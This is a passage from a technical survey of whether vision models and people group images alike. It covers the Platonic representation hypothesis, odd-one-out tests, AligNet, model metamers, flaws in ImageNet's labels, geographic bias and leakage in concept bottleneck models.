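The predictions become almost identical, but the embeddings stay as different as before. So two classifiers can both get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible training error and still arrange their categories quite differently.

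Something like this can happen in ordinary training. Nielsen and colleagues trained the same network twice on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. One run placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. The test errors were 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. This is evidence that equally good models can differ. It doesn't show that models with nearly equal predictions can differ, because the KL divergence between these two models' predictions was about 1.1. The embeddings also had only two dimensions, which left little room for each category to have many neighbours. With hundreds of dimensions, trucks could be close to cars, ships and buses at once. In a separate experiment on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

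Nielsen and colleagues also define a distance between models that does guarantee similar representations when it is small enough. It compares log-probabilities, so it doesn't ignore unlikely categories. If two models are within ε of each other, the difference between their representations, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of values in the embedding. For an embedding of 768 values, the guarantee is therefore informative only if ε is below about 0.00065. The CIFAR-10 models were too far apart for it to apply even with embeddings of two values.

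These results are compatible with Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, which guarantees that some translation exists, however complicated, while Nielsen and colleagues ask for a linear one. After Nielsen's rearrangement, each category still has its own cluster, so a lookup table could translate "zebra" from one model to the other. But the rearrangement destroys the relations between categories, including any direction for "striped" or "vehicle" that runs across several of them. Both guarantees fail for much the same reason when agreement is measured by KL divergence, which gives little weight to outcomes that an agent considers unlikely. The divergence between two agents can therefore be small even when they disagree about unlikely outcomes that their concepts depend on.

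A model's accuracy is therefore poor evidence about how its categories relate to each other. Its ranking of wrong answers is more informative. The identifiability results cover only the embedding and the final weights. It is an open question whether similar results hold for earlier layers, where most interpretability work takes place.

### Convergence as in evolution

Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have very different ancestors but almost the same shape, because all of them had to swim fast. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (May 2026) proposes that different learners likewise arrive at the same abstraction when they face similar environments and pressures, and when there are few good solutions.

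The strongest pressure toward shared concepts is the need to save memory and computation. An exact description of an apple's atoms would take around 10²⁵ numbers, but the apple's position and momentum are enough for many purposes. For this reason, the post predicts that almost any learner will discover objects in space, and that learners that use human data will also discover apples, chairs and smiles.

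Convergence in evolution also has preconditions. The shark's shape depends on having a spine, and squid, which hunt in the same water without one, look nothing like sharks. The post argues that networks have preconditions too, and gives the example of image classifiers, which develop more human-like categories when trained on several resolutions of an image at once.

The post differs from the natural abstraction hypothesis in how it explains the agreement. Like the Platonic representation hypothesis, a related idea about large models, it accepts that learners converge. But it denies that convergence alone shows that the abstractions are features of the world, since they may be features of learners under similar pressure. On this view, natural latents are one of several sources of convergence. Agreement between people and models would be real and useful, but liable to disappear when the architecture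 or the training changes.

Critics doubted that the two explanations can be separated. One pointed out that wings evolved several times because physical laws limit the ways of flying, so convergence and the structure of the world are parts of the same phenomenon. A second critic, commenting on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, argued that the pressures that matter, to predict well and to use time and memory efficiently, are close to universal. If agents had to share more than these pressures, the hypothesis would be too weak to be interesting. This critic expected agents with different senses to agree on many abstractions and also to have some peculiar ones.

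Another exchange concerned whether the world contains natural groups. Colours that form a tight cluster when described by their amounts of red, green and blue may not do so when described by hue, saturation and lightness. One commenter inferred that natural clusters require a naturally correct way of describing things. Another replied with an example of points that came from two sources and were then stretched until no clusters were visible. The shortest description of the points still includes two sources, and would under almost any redescription. Natural latents have a similar advantage, because reversibly recoding each observation doesn't affect mediation or redundancy. But they still depend on how we divide the world into observations, so a version of the first commenter's worry applies to that division.

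The objection about wings is right that shared pressures produce convergence only if the world rewards the same solution each time. But the distinction is still useful, because we can keep the images fixed, change what training rewards, and see which concepts survive. Mehta and Bonner's experiment with coarse labels did something like this. Networks trained on the same ImageNet photographs developed a human-like organisation when the labels were broad classes of objects, but not when they were classes based on pixel statistics. So the dataset alone doesn't determine the concepts. A defender of natural abstractions could reply that sorting pictures by pixel statistics doesn't require general abilities, and so doesn't require natural abstractions either. This is consistent with the hypothesis, but a defender who says it concedes that, for the vision models people build, the training task matters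 as well as the world in the photographs.

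## How far vision models and people group images alike

The theory of natural latents gives reasons to expect some agreement between models and people, but no way to predict how much. Researchers measure this agreement by giving both the same pictures and comparing how each groups them.

### From an embedding to a choice

In an *odd-one-out* test, a person sees three pictures and picks the one that fits least well with the other two. This shows which two pictures the person finds most alike without asking them to name anything. People have made 4.7 million such choices for THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of objects. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) uses these choices to compare people with neural networks.

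A model can take the same test. For each pair of pictures, researchers compute the dot product of the two embeddings. The pair with the highest value counts as the most similar, and the picture left over is the odd one out. Dot products can also give probabilities:

p(i and j belong together) = exp(vᵢ·vⱼ) / [exp(vᵢ·vⱼ) + exp(vᵢ·vₖ) + exp(vⱼ·vₖ)]

Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, give the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat, because background colour and texture count for more in their embeddings. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one for sandy colours and one for being a mammal, with the values (2, 1) for the fox, (2, 0) for the starfish and (1, 1) for the cat. The last two columns show what happens if we double the mammal number for every picture:

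| Pair | Odd one out | Dot product | Probability | Dot product, mammal doubled | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and starfish | cat | 4 | 66.5% | 4 | 11.7% |
| Fox and cat | starfish | 3 | 24.5% | 6 | 86.7% |
| Starfish and cat | fox | 2 | 9.0% | 2 | 1.6% |

The adjusted embedding gives the human answer instead of the model's usual one, although it contains the same information as the original. A model can therefore have the concept that people use and still fail an odd-one-out test, only because that concept has too little weight in its embedding.

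Random guessing matches people's choices a third of the time. No model can match every choice, because people disagree with each other. On THINGS, this disagreement limits accuracy to about 67%.

For larger sets of pictures, researchers use *representational similarity analysis* (RSA). They compute the similarity of every pair, arrange the results in a matrix, and compute the rank correlation between its entries and those of a matrix from another model or from people's judgments. Because RSA uses only the similarities, it can compare networks with different numbers of units, but it can't show whether people can interpret those units. When Bau and colleagues rotated a layer of AlexNet, most of the concept detectors disappeared, but the similarity of every pair stayed the same.

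### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they differ in training data, objective and type of input. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Photographs and captions are like shadows of the same world, and a good enough learner should be able to infer what that world is like from either.

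Their main measure is the overlap between nearest neighbours. For each picture i, they find the k most similar pictures according to one model, A(i), and according to the other, B(i). The score is the average over all pictures of

|A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

If two models each pick ten neighbours for a photograph of a bicycle and four of these are the same, that photograph scores 0.4.

Huh and colleagues applied this to 78 vision models. Those that performed well on many different tasks had similar neighbourhoods, while weaker models varied more. They then compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbourhoods resembled those of the vision models. The highest score was only 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, though chance would give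 only about 0.1 shared neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is poor agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

They suggest three causes of convergence. Few representations work well for many tasks, so training a network on many tasks limits which ones it can use. Larger networks are more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one. Training also favours simple solutions, which should keep large networks from settling on needlessly complicated ones.

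To show what the shared representation could be, they consider a network that learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together or at unrelated times. In an idealised world, the dot product of the two embeddings approaches, apart from a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

This is the pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how many times more often two things occur together than they would by chance. If bicycles and helmets occur together eight times as often, it is log 8, or about 2.1. If every event corresponds to exactly one image and one caption, a network trained on images and a network trained on text will learn the same similarities. That condition doesn't hold in the real world, because a caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows, and no photograph can express a belief in freedom of speech. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that developers often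 want AI to resemble people, which could make models converge on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

### Neighbours, distances and scale

Several studies in 2026 re-examined this evidence. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some of the apparent convergence comes from the size of the networks. They looked at measures such as *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which is the cosine similarity between two similarity matrices after each is centred and written as one long list. CKA rises with the width of the networks, even for unrelated random numbers. Researchers also tend to report the best score over all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs that could score highly by chance.

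To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues randomly reassign the captions to the images, recompute the final score, and repeat this many times. They set a threshold t that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, then convert each raw score s to (s − t)/(1 − t), or to zero if s is below t. With a threshold of 0.30, for example, a raw score of 0.37 becomes 0.10. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which things are near each other but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

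Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, showed that how much two models' nearest neighbours overlap depends on how many pictures there are to choose from. In a set of 1,024, a picture's nearest neighbour may be only vaguely related to it, because nothing closer is available. When they enlarged the set to 15 million, the overlap between DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For a photograph of a car in the larger set, the vision model may find another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. But the overlap stayed stable when they compared the nearest 1% of the set instead of a fixed number of neighbours. Image and text models therefore agree on broad categories but not on finer distinctions.

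Agreement between pairs of vision models fell far less as the set grew. On ImageNet photographs, the RSA correlation was about 0.95 for models from the same family and 0.82 for DINOv2 and DINOv3, which count as different families here despite their common ancestry. An image model paired with a text model scored only 51–58% as high as two vision models. On whether vision models share concepts with each other, the results of Koepke and colleagues are therefore more encouraging than the paper's title suggests.

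The other dispute is over distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Gröger and colleagues compared a local measure that ignores distances with global measures that use them. The paper adds a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, it links all the pictures into a tree with the smallest possible total length, then counts the links that two models' trees share. After calibration, this overlap also rose with the models' capacity. When the lengths of the shared links also had to match, agreement weakened and the trend flattened.

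The strictest requirements would be hard for almost any two models to meet. A shared link gets the weight exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂|/τ), where d₁ and d₂ are its relative lengths in the two models and τ is the tolerance. If the lengths differ by 20%, the weight is 0.83 for τ = 1 but practically zero for τ = 0.01, where even a 1% difference reduces it to 0.37. When nearly every weight is close to zero, larger models have little room to score higher than smaller ones.

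Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) raise a different problem in *From Plato to Aristotle*. A tree of this kind always links every picture to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88% of the shared links in the image–text pairs they studied, so the supposedly global measure mostly repeats the local one. They also question the evidence against global convergence. In one family of language models, the correlation between CKA and model size changed from 0.68 to −0.85 when they calibrated the best score over all layers. But when they fixed the layer in advance, calibration did not reverse the trend. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

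Matching neighbours probably matter more for shared concepts than matching distances do, as long as the neighbours are close enough to test the concept. A varied set of 1,024 pictures may include only one zebra. Its nearest neighbours could then be horses and cows in both models, whether or not either model has a category for zebras.

### Dimensions that many networks share

Overall scores don't show what models have in common. *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2024) examined more than 200,000 dimensions of vision networks that differed in starting weights, architecture or task. Each dimension was a principal component, one of a set of perpendicular directions chosen to capture as much of the variation in a layer's activations as possible. For each one, Chen and Bonner fitted a linear formula that predicts its values from another network's activations, then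 tested the formula on new photographs. A dimension is universal if it can be predicted well from most other networks. They also tried to predict each dimension from brain scans of eight people who had looked at the same 872 photographs.

Most dimensions were specific to one network and unrelated to the brain scans. A small number appeared in almost every network and were by far the easiest to predict from the brain scans. In late layers, these shared dimensions grouped photographs by subjects such as people, animals, food and sports. Untrained networks also had shared dimensions, but these reflected simple properties such as gradual changes in brightness and were much less related to the brain scans. Training therefore makes the dimensions that networks share more human-like.

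That core may be small. When Chen and Bonner reduced each network to its five or ten most universal dimensions, its RSA correlation with the brain hardly changed, and on average it rose slightly. This also shows how little RSA can detect. Ten dimensions may be enough to separate food from animals, but they can't hold thousands of concepts like "striped" or "wheel". Since removing nearly everything else barely changes the score, we can't tell from a high score whether a network shares those concepts with people.

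Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, looked more closely at what the shared dimensions contain. They broke down each of 162 models' similarity matrices for 22,248 photographs of objects into 50 dimensions without negative values, then scored each dimension by how consistently it recurred in the other models. The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, where 1 means perfect recurrence. Separate runs of the analysis on the same model reached only about 0.84, so the most consistent dimensions recurred about 64% as well as they could have.

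Participants looked at the 64 top images for each of 1,059 dimensions and decided whether the images shared an object or idea, a visual appearance, both, or neither. They answered "neither" 78% of the time for the least universal dimensions and 4% of the time for the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% involved a shared object or idea. This is the best direct evidence that people can recognise what models have in common, although the test used only top images, which are usually easier to interpret than the rest.

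Neither a model's size nor its accuracy on ImageNet predicted how universal its dimensions were, and architecture made no reliable difference. But in one group of 25 networks with the same design and training images, those trained to recognise objects or scenes had more universal dimensions than those trained on tasks like removing noise. A network trained only on faces scored about half as high on universality as similar ones trained on varied objects. The claim that universality arises whatever the design therefore holds only if the training images are reasonably varied and the task is reasonably meaningful. The researchers note that their models mostly perform tasks that people find useful, and that their pictures show everyday objects.

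The more universal a model's dimensions were, the better it predicted people's odd-one-out choices, with a correlation of 0.76. But even the more universal half of a model's dimensions predicted only 42% of choices on average, about a quarter of the way from guessing (33%) to the ceiling (about 67%). The other half predicted 37%.

### Where people and models differ

In 2023, Muttenthaler and colleagues found that a model's training data and objective affected its agreement with people more than its size did. Later comparisons often found the same. Making models larger was therefore unlikely to make them group images as people do, and researchers began to look for the specific ways in which the groupings differed.

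For their 2024 study, Mahner and colleagues had the classifier VGG-16 make 20 million odd-one-out choices. They derived 70 dimensions that explain these choices, and 68 for people in the same way. Two experts rated each dimension as mainly visual (such as "round" or "green"), mainly semantic (such as "food"), mixed or unclear. Semantic dimensions dominated for people, while visual and mixed ones had much more influence in VGG-16. Four other networks showed the same bias.

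A direct comparison with the human dimensions showed that VGG-16's dimensions were only approximations and less consistent than their labels implied. They had often looked convincing because heatmaps highlighted the expected parts of the pictures and images generated to maximise a dimension matched its label. VGG-16 dates from 2014, and the 2026 study suggests that the dimensions many models share are more semantic than those of a typical single network.

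The most detailed comparison of this kind is by Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, which the journal Nature published in November 2025. They collected odd-one-out choices from 473 people for three kinds of triplet and counted how often a model gave the same answer as the majority. They then retrained the models to be more human-like and repeated the test:

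| What the triplet tests | Original models | After alignment | Typical person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse: relations between very different things | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Fine: differences within one category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Boundary: where one category ends and another begins | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The original models did well on the boundary triplets and much worse on the other two kinds. A standard classifier, ViT-B, got 36.1% on the coarse triplets, hardly better than guessing. Its embedding placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. This does little harm to a classifier, which can work well wherever its clusters lie, as Nielsen and colleagues showed.

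DINOv2 had the highest coarse score of the original models. This is hard to reconcile with the link Colin and colleagues found between coarse agreement and readable features, because DINOv2's features were among the hardest to read. The two studies may have used different layers or versions of the models, but the conflict is another reason to be cautious about a correlation based on six models.

### Teaching a model human similarities

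The THINGS judgments cover too few pictures to retrain a large model directly. It would overfit to them and lose much of what it had already learned. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore used the judgments to build a "teacher" that could produce many more, a method they call AligNet:

1. They took a version of SigLIP and left its weights alone. On top of it, they trained a linear adjustment of the embedding, x′ = Wx + b, to reproduce people's choices in THINGS. The targets were probabilities, so that the teacher would also learn how uncertain people were. A penalty kept W close to a uniform scaling, which would preserve the order of the similarities.
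2. They ran the ImageNet photographs through the teacher and sorted them into clusters of related things. They then formed triplets with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probability for each pair. This gave them millions of synthetic judgments.
3. They trained other models, the "students", to give the same probabilities. The error is the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's probabilities, plus a penalty for moving the student's weights far from their original values.

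In the example of the fox, starfish and cat, the KL divergence is 0.87 if the teacher has the embedding with the doubled mammal number and the student has the original. It would fall to zero if the student's mammal number were doubled too.

The teacher matched 61.7% of people's choices in THINGS, close to the ceiling. It needed only a linear adjustment to SigLIP's embedding, so the embedding must already have contained most of the information needed to predict the choices. At least for SigLIP, the model seems to have differed from people largely in how much weight it gave each property.

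After alignment, all the students did better than a typical person on the coarse triplets. This is possible because the test compares each answer with the majority's. If 70% of people pick the starfish, a model that picks it matches the majority, but a randomly chosen person has only a 70% chance of doing so. The models' uncertainty also became more human-like, as its correlation with how long people took to answer coarse triplets rose from at most 0.18 to around 0.5. When an aligned and an unaligned model disagreed, every participant in a follow-up study sided more often with the aligned one. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which process both text and images, did about as well as the better unaligned vision models, so training on language doesn't remove the problem by itself.

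Alignment also helped the models learn a category from a single labelled picture. Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, and DINOv2 became 2.7 times as accurate at identifying pet breeds. A human-like arrangement can help because it places lizards near other animals, so one picture of a lizard is a better guide to what else is an animal. The aligned models also did better on four tests in which the training and test pictures came from different subgroups of the same categories. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that people find easier than models do, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

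The aligned models also became much more similar to each other, but this isn't evidence for the Platonic hypothesis, because they all learned from the same teacher. Some of the improvement on coarse triplets was to be expected, since the synthetic triplets always contrasted two broad clusters. Muttenthaler and colleagues add that their models don't account for the context of a judgment, and that people from different cultures may group things differently.

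### From similar geometry to shared concepts

A model and a person could agree on every triplet and still have different concepts. Suppose a person groups animals together because they are animals, and a model groups the same photographs because they contain fur or a pair of eyes. If the test set includes only ordinary animals and furniture, their similarity matrices could be identical. Adding a plush toy or an earthworm would reveal the difference, because the toy has fur and eyes and the earthworm has neither.

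*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a more general objection to the Platonic hypothesis, arguing that similar internal structure isn't enough to establish what a model represents. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. If a state responds to horses and also to cows on dark nights, we need a reason to say that it means "horse" and is sometimes mistaken, rather than that it means "horse or cow on a dark night". Comparing two models can't supply that reason, because both could make the same mistakes.

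Researchers can look for hidden differences by searching for pictures that people can tell apart but a model can't. Vision scientists call two lights *metamers* if they differ physically but look the same to people. In 2023, Jenelle Feather and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks, in experiments that *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises. To make a model metamer, they recorded the activations that a photograph produced in one layer of a network, then adjusted a synthetic image until it produced matching activations. They asked people to assign each synthetic image to one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

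People could still recognise some of the metamers made from early layers. Those made from late layers looked like noise, and people did little better than guessing. So a layer in which dogs and cars are clearly separate can give almost the same activations for a photograph of a dog and for an image that nobody would call a dog. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, was the most effective remedy that Feather and colleagues tried. It made the metamers easier to recognise, but none of the remedies made them as recognisable to people as they were to the networks.

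The panda that a classifier labels as a gibbon shows the opposite mismatch, because noise that people can't see changes the network's label. The two cases show that a model's categories can be both too broad and too narrow by human standards. Neither mismatch would show up in a similarity matrix for ordinary photographs.

Metamers are weaker evidence about how a model groups photographs, because they are optimised images and share the weakness that Geirhos and colleagues found in feature visualisations. The results also depend on the search method. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) looked for images that differ as much as possible from the original while keeping the network's response. For late layers of standard networks, other networks recognised these images far more accurately than they recognised metamers, even though the images were further from the original. So a late layer can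 give equivalent responses to very different pictures that are still recognisable, as well as to metamers that look like noise.

The mismatch also seems largely specific to each model. According to *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025), people recognise a model's metamers better if other models recognise them too. The study then generated images to match the late-layer activations of several networks at once. With a suitable optimisation method, these images looked natural and were recognisable, unlike the late-layer metamers of single networks.

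This fits with the work on universal dimensions, which used different methods and ordinary photographs. In both cases, what several networks share is closer to human vision than what is unique to one. Someone who has named a feature could therefore check whether independently trained models have a similar one, and trust the name less if they don't. But models trained on similar photographs can share a shortcut. If nearly all the cows in their training images stand on grass, every model could have a feature that responds to the grass.

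## Labels and language as common ground

When nearly every cow in the training images stands on grass, the images alone don't settle whether a feature should track cows or grass. People can narrow this down by putting their own categories into training, usually as labels or captions. A person and a model can have four kinds of common ground, illustrated here with stoves:

| What they share | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
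|---|---|---|
| Images | which stoves and kitchens both have seen | whether stoves form a group at all |
| Labels | which of the labelled pictures count as stoves | what those pictures have in common, and whether a charcoal fire belongs with them |
| Language | how "stove" relates to words such as "kitchen" and "pan" | which property of a picture goes with each word |
| Purposes | which things people cook on | what those things look like |

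### Where ImageNet's categories came from

ImageNet's builders took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms into sets, each with a definition. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) report in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* that the builders collected pictures from the web and assigned preliminary labels from the descriptions that came with them. Paid workers then read the category's definition and checked whether the picture showed it, without seeing any alternative categories.

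The category "tiger cat" shows how this can go wrong. WordNet defines it as a cat with a striped coat, which overlaps with another ImageNet category, "tabby". The pictures also include South American wild cats and many tigers. When Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, on the training pictures of "tiger cats", it classified 57.2% as tabbies, 23.8% as tigers and only 6.9% as tiger cats. Some categories lost their WordNet meaning entirely. WordNet defines a "sunglass" as a lens for starting fires, but ImageNet's pictures show sunglasses, which already have their own category. A network can separate such duplicate categories only by accidental differences between the two sets of pictures, so training on these labels rewards a distinction that no person makes.

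Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the 50,000 photographs on which researchers usually test ImageNet classifiers. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the photographs showed objects from several categories, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. The original label typically reflected the search query used to find the picture, and often didn't name the most prominent object.

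Scattered errors may do little harm, because a network learns each category from many examples. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, looked at the 1,892 test photographs for which none of 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet labels predicted the given label. Of those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. So for about a fifth of all the wrong labels, all 66 classifiers predicted something else.

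But a network can learn systematic errors. The accuracies that Volkov and colleagues report for EVA-02, the best supervised model they tested, let us estimate how often this happens. EVA-02 gave a correct label to 34% of the 4,150 photographs that had a wrong original label but showed something from another ImageNet category. It must also have given the original, wrong label to at least 33% of them, because its agreement with the original labels is too high to come from the correctly labelled photographs alone. If the errors were random, the network would almost never repeat them. Some of these photographs are probably hard cases, such as nearly identical species of snake, in which the network and the workers made the same mistake. Others may reflect ImageNet's own usage. All the test photographs labelled "canoe" show kayaks, as do many of the training photographs, so a network that classifies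 a kayak as a canoe may have learned ImageNet's category correctly.

People don't fully agree on the categories either. Guo compared two human relabellings of the same photographs, and the two agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of the photographs.

### What counts as a stove

Even a carefully defined label can cover things that look very different from one country to another. For *GeoDE*, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) paid more than 4,500 people around the world to photograph 40 kinds of object. At first the photographers sent in too few stoves, so the researchers clarified that a stove was any electric, gas or induction cooking surface. Stoves with one or two burners came mostly from Africa and Southeast Asia. CLIP recognised 95% of the stoves from the Americas but only 67% of those from East Asia.

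By that definition, a charcoal fire isn't a stove. But Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from homes in 63 countries, includes a picture of charcoal from Togo labelled "stove/hob". A model that doesn't recognise charcoal as a stove is therefore right according to one dataset and wrong according to the other.

Dollar Street also records each household's income. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) found that six recognition systems were about ten percentage points less accurate on its photos from homes with less than $50 a month than on those from homes with more than $3,500. They attributed the gap partly to a shortage of training images from poorer regions and partly to the practice of finding images with English word lists. Searching for the Hindi translation of an English word brings up visibly different pictures.

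The gap persists in DINOv3, which Siméoni and colleagues report is 69.6% accurate for low-income homes and 90.9% accurate for high-income ones. DINOv3 learned from images alone, so faulty labels in its main training can't be the cause, although researchers still need labelled examples to attach names to its embeddings. According to *STAMP* (2026), better models improve accuracy for all income groups, but more for richer households.

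More varied images would solve only part of the problem, because annotators also define categories differently. *Classification Drives Geographic Bias in Street Scene Segmentation* (2024) reports that models trained on European street scenes often mistook African minibuses for cars. In Europe, annotators might label a similar vehicle as a car. Adding minibuses to the training set would help only if annotators agreed on which vehicles count as buses.

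### Words from captions

A caption can mention anything in a picture, and its words are already related to each other. Because CLIP learned to match photographs with their captions, anyone can embed the words "a photo of a stove" and compute the cosine similarity between that embedding and a photograph's. This embedding gives a direction in the image space for "stove" without anyone having to find it first.

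But this matches whole embeddings to whole texts, and individual features may still be hard to understand. In the experiments with human observers, CLIP's and SigLIP's features were no easier to understand than those of a classifier trained on labels.

The training error also doesn't force the network to use words as people do. Suppose a photograph has the caption "a dog chasing a cat". A network that registers only "dog" and "cat" will match the photograph to its caption unless the same training step includes "a cat chasing a dog". If both captions appear together in one step out of 1,000 and the network can't distinguish them, its error for the photograph is log 2 = 0.69 in that step, but only 0.0007 on average. Training therefore does little to teach it who is chasing whom. This may help explain why CLIP tends to give weight to separate nouns at the expense of the sentence as a whole,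 which *Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) mentions.

Ambiguous words cause another mismatch. ImageNet has separate categories for the bird and the machine called "crane", but the phrase "a photo of a crane" has only one embedding. A person would work out the meaning from context.

Words also have default meanings, which depend on who wrote the captions. In *Incorporating Geo-Diverse Knowledge into Prompting for Increased Geographical Robustness in Object Recognition*, Buettner, Malakouti and colleagues (2024) suspected that a plain CLIP prompt such as "a photo of a stove" fits richer regions best. Adding the country, as in "a photo of a stove in Burundi", raised accuracy by up to 5.4 percentage points for Africa and 2.6 for Asia. So CLIP had learned something about how objects vary between countries that the plain word didn't bring out. A low score for "stove" may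 therefore not mean that CLIP lacks a concept of the kind of stove shown.

Training with language seems to help models recognize unusual examples of a category. Volkov and colleagues found that accuracy fell on toys, drawings and other imitations by 9.8 points for EfficientNetV2, a classifier trained on labels, and by 7.3 for DINOv3, but by only 4.2 for SigLIP 2. They suggest that training with language is the reason. However, EVA-02, which they group with the supervised models, also lost only 4.2 points, so language can't be the only way to get this benefit.

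### Sorting things by use

People often group things by what they do with them. DeVries and colleagues noticed that some of Dollar Street's "refrigerators" were pots for keeping food cool. Nwatu and colleagues relabelled the whole collection by use, replacing "bed", for example, with "object that provides a place to sleep", which also fits a straw mat. When 21 people from seven countries checked the descriptions, they judged that the description fitted the picture 90% of the time.

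The researchers then used either the names or the descriptions to retrieve photographs with CLIP. The descriptions narrowed the gap in retrieval between richer and poorer homes by a median of 6 percentage points, and by 11 with SigLIP 2, but they made retrieval worse overall. When the researchers searched for dishwashers with a description of an object that cleans dishes and utensils, CLIP returned pictures of utensils. Combining the name with the use worked better for poorer homes and slightly worse for richer ones.

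An object's use can't replace its appearance, as charcoal shows. In the photograph from Togo, people use it to heat food, but in one from Malawi they use it to clean their teeth. The lumps may look the same in both, so a network can distinguish the two uses only if something else in the picture indicates them. People put a mat and a bed in the same category because they share a purpose, but a network can't recognise either of them from that purpose.

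### Concept bottleneck models

Labels and captions normally apply to a network's output. In 2020 Koh and colleagues introduced *concept bottleneck models*, which put named human concepts in the middle of the network. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) explains that the first part of the model turns an image into a score for each concept, such as "black wings" or "medium-sized". The second part uses these scores to predict the answer, such as the species of a bird. The training images are labeled with both concepts and species, and training usually reduces the errors in predicting each.

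This should let a user read the scores, correct a wrong one, and see how the answer changes. For example, a radiologist who sees bone spurs on an X-ray could set the bone-spur score to 1. If the answers improve as people correct more scores, that is evidence that the model uses the concepts as intended.

But a score can be right about its concept and also carry information about something else, which researchers call *concept leakage*. Suppose a model has to distinguish three equally common species using only a score for wing colour:

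| Bird | Dark wings? | "Dark wings" score |
|---|---|---|
| Raven | yes | 0.98 |
| Male blackbird | yes | 0.90 |
| Egret | no | 0.02 |

Someone who knew only whether the wings were dark could identify the egret but would have to guess between the other two species, so they would be right at most 67% of the time. The second part of the model can set cut-offs on the score at 0.5 and 0.94 and be right every time. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage by this difference in accuracy, which is 33 percentage points here. The true wing colour carries 0.92 bits of information about the species, and the score carries 1.58.

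Concept accuracy, the usual check, doesn't detect this. With a cut-off of 0.5, the score is right about every bird's wings, so its accuracy is 100%. Marconato and colleagues make the general point that concept labels don't prevent leakage and concept accuracy doesn't reveal it. A correction would reveal it, though. If a birdwatcher confirms that the blackbird's wings are dark by changing the score from 0.90 to 1, the model changes its answer to "raven".

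Training can easily produce such a code. Lowering the blackbird's score from 0.98 to 0.90 raises its concept error, −log p, by only 0.085. Without that difference in scores, the model could do no better than give ravens and blackbirds a probability of 50% each, which gives a species error of 0.69. If the two errors count equally, leakage lowers their total considerably.

### Measuring leakage and reducing it

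Researchers have known about leakage since 2021, and some newer designs still have it. One test scrambles the concept values, so that a model relying on their meaning should do no better than chance. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies this test to two collections of small photographs, where chance accuracy is 10% and 1%. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage. A design that gets its concept scores from CLIP instead of human labels leaked strongly, because its last step could predict the category from the exact sizes of the scores.

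*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs by how much more information their predicted concepts carry about the answer than the true concepts do. The standard design scored 0.052, and two designs with richer representations of each concept scored 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth scored only 0.002, but it predicts the answer directly from the image, so its concepts don't have to carry extra information. A user who relied on those concepts to explain the answer would still be misled. Each design was trained only once, so the small differences between scores mean little.

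The simplest remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1, which would remove the difference between 0.98 and 0.90. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses some models that do this. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* instead restricts which concepts can influence each other and which can influence each answer, so that fewer irrelevant scores can carry a code.

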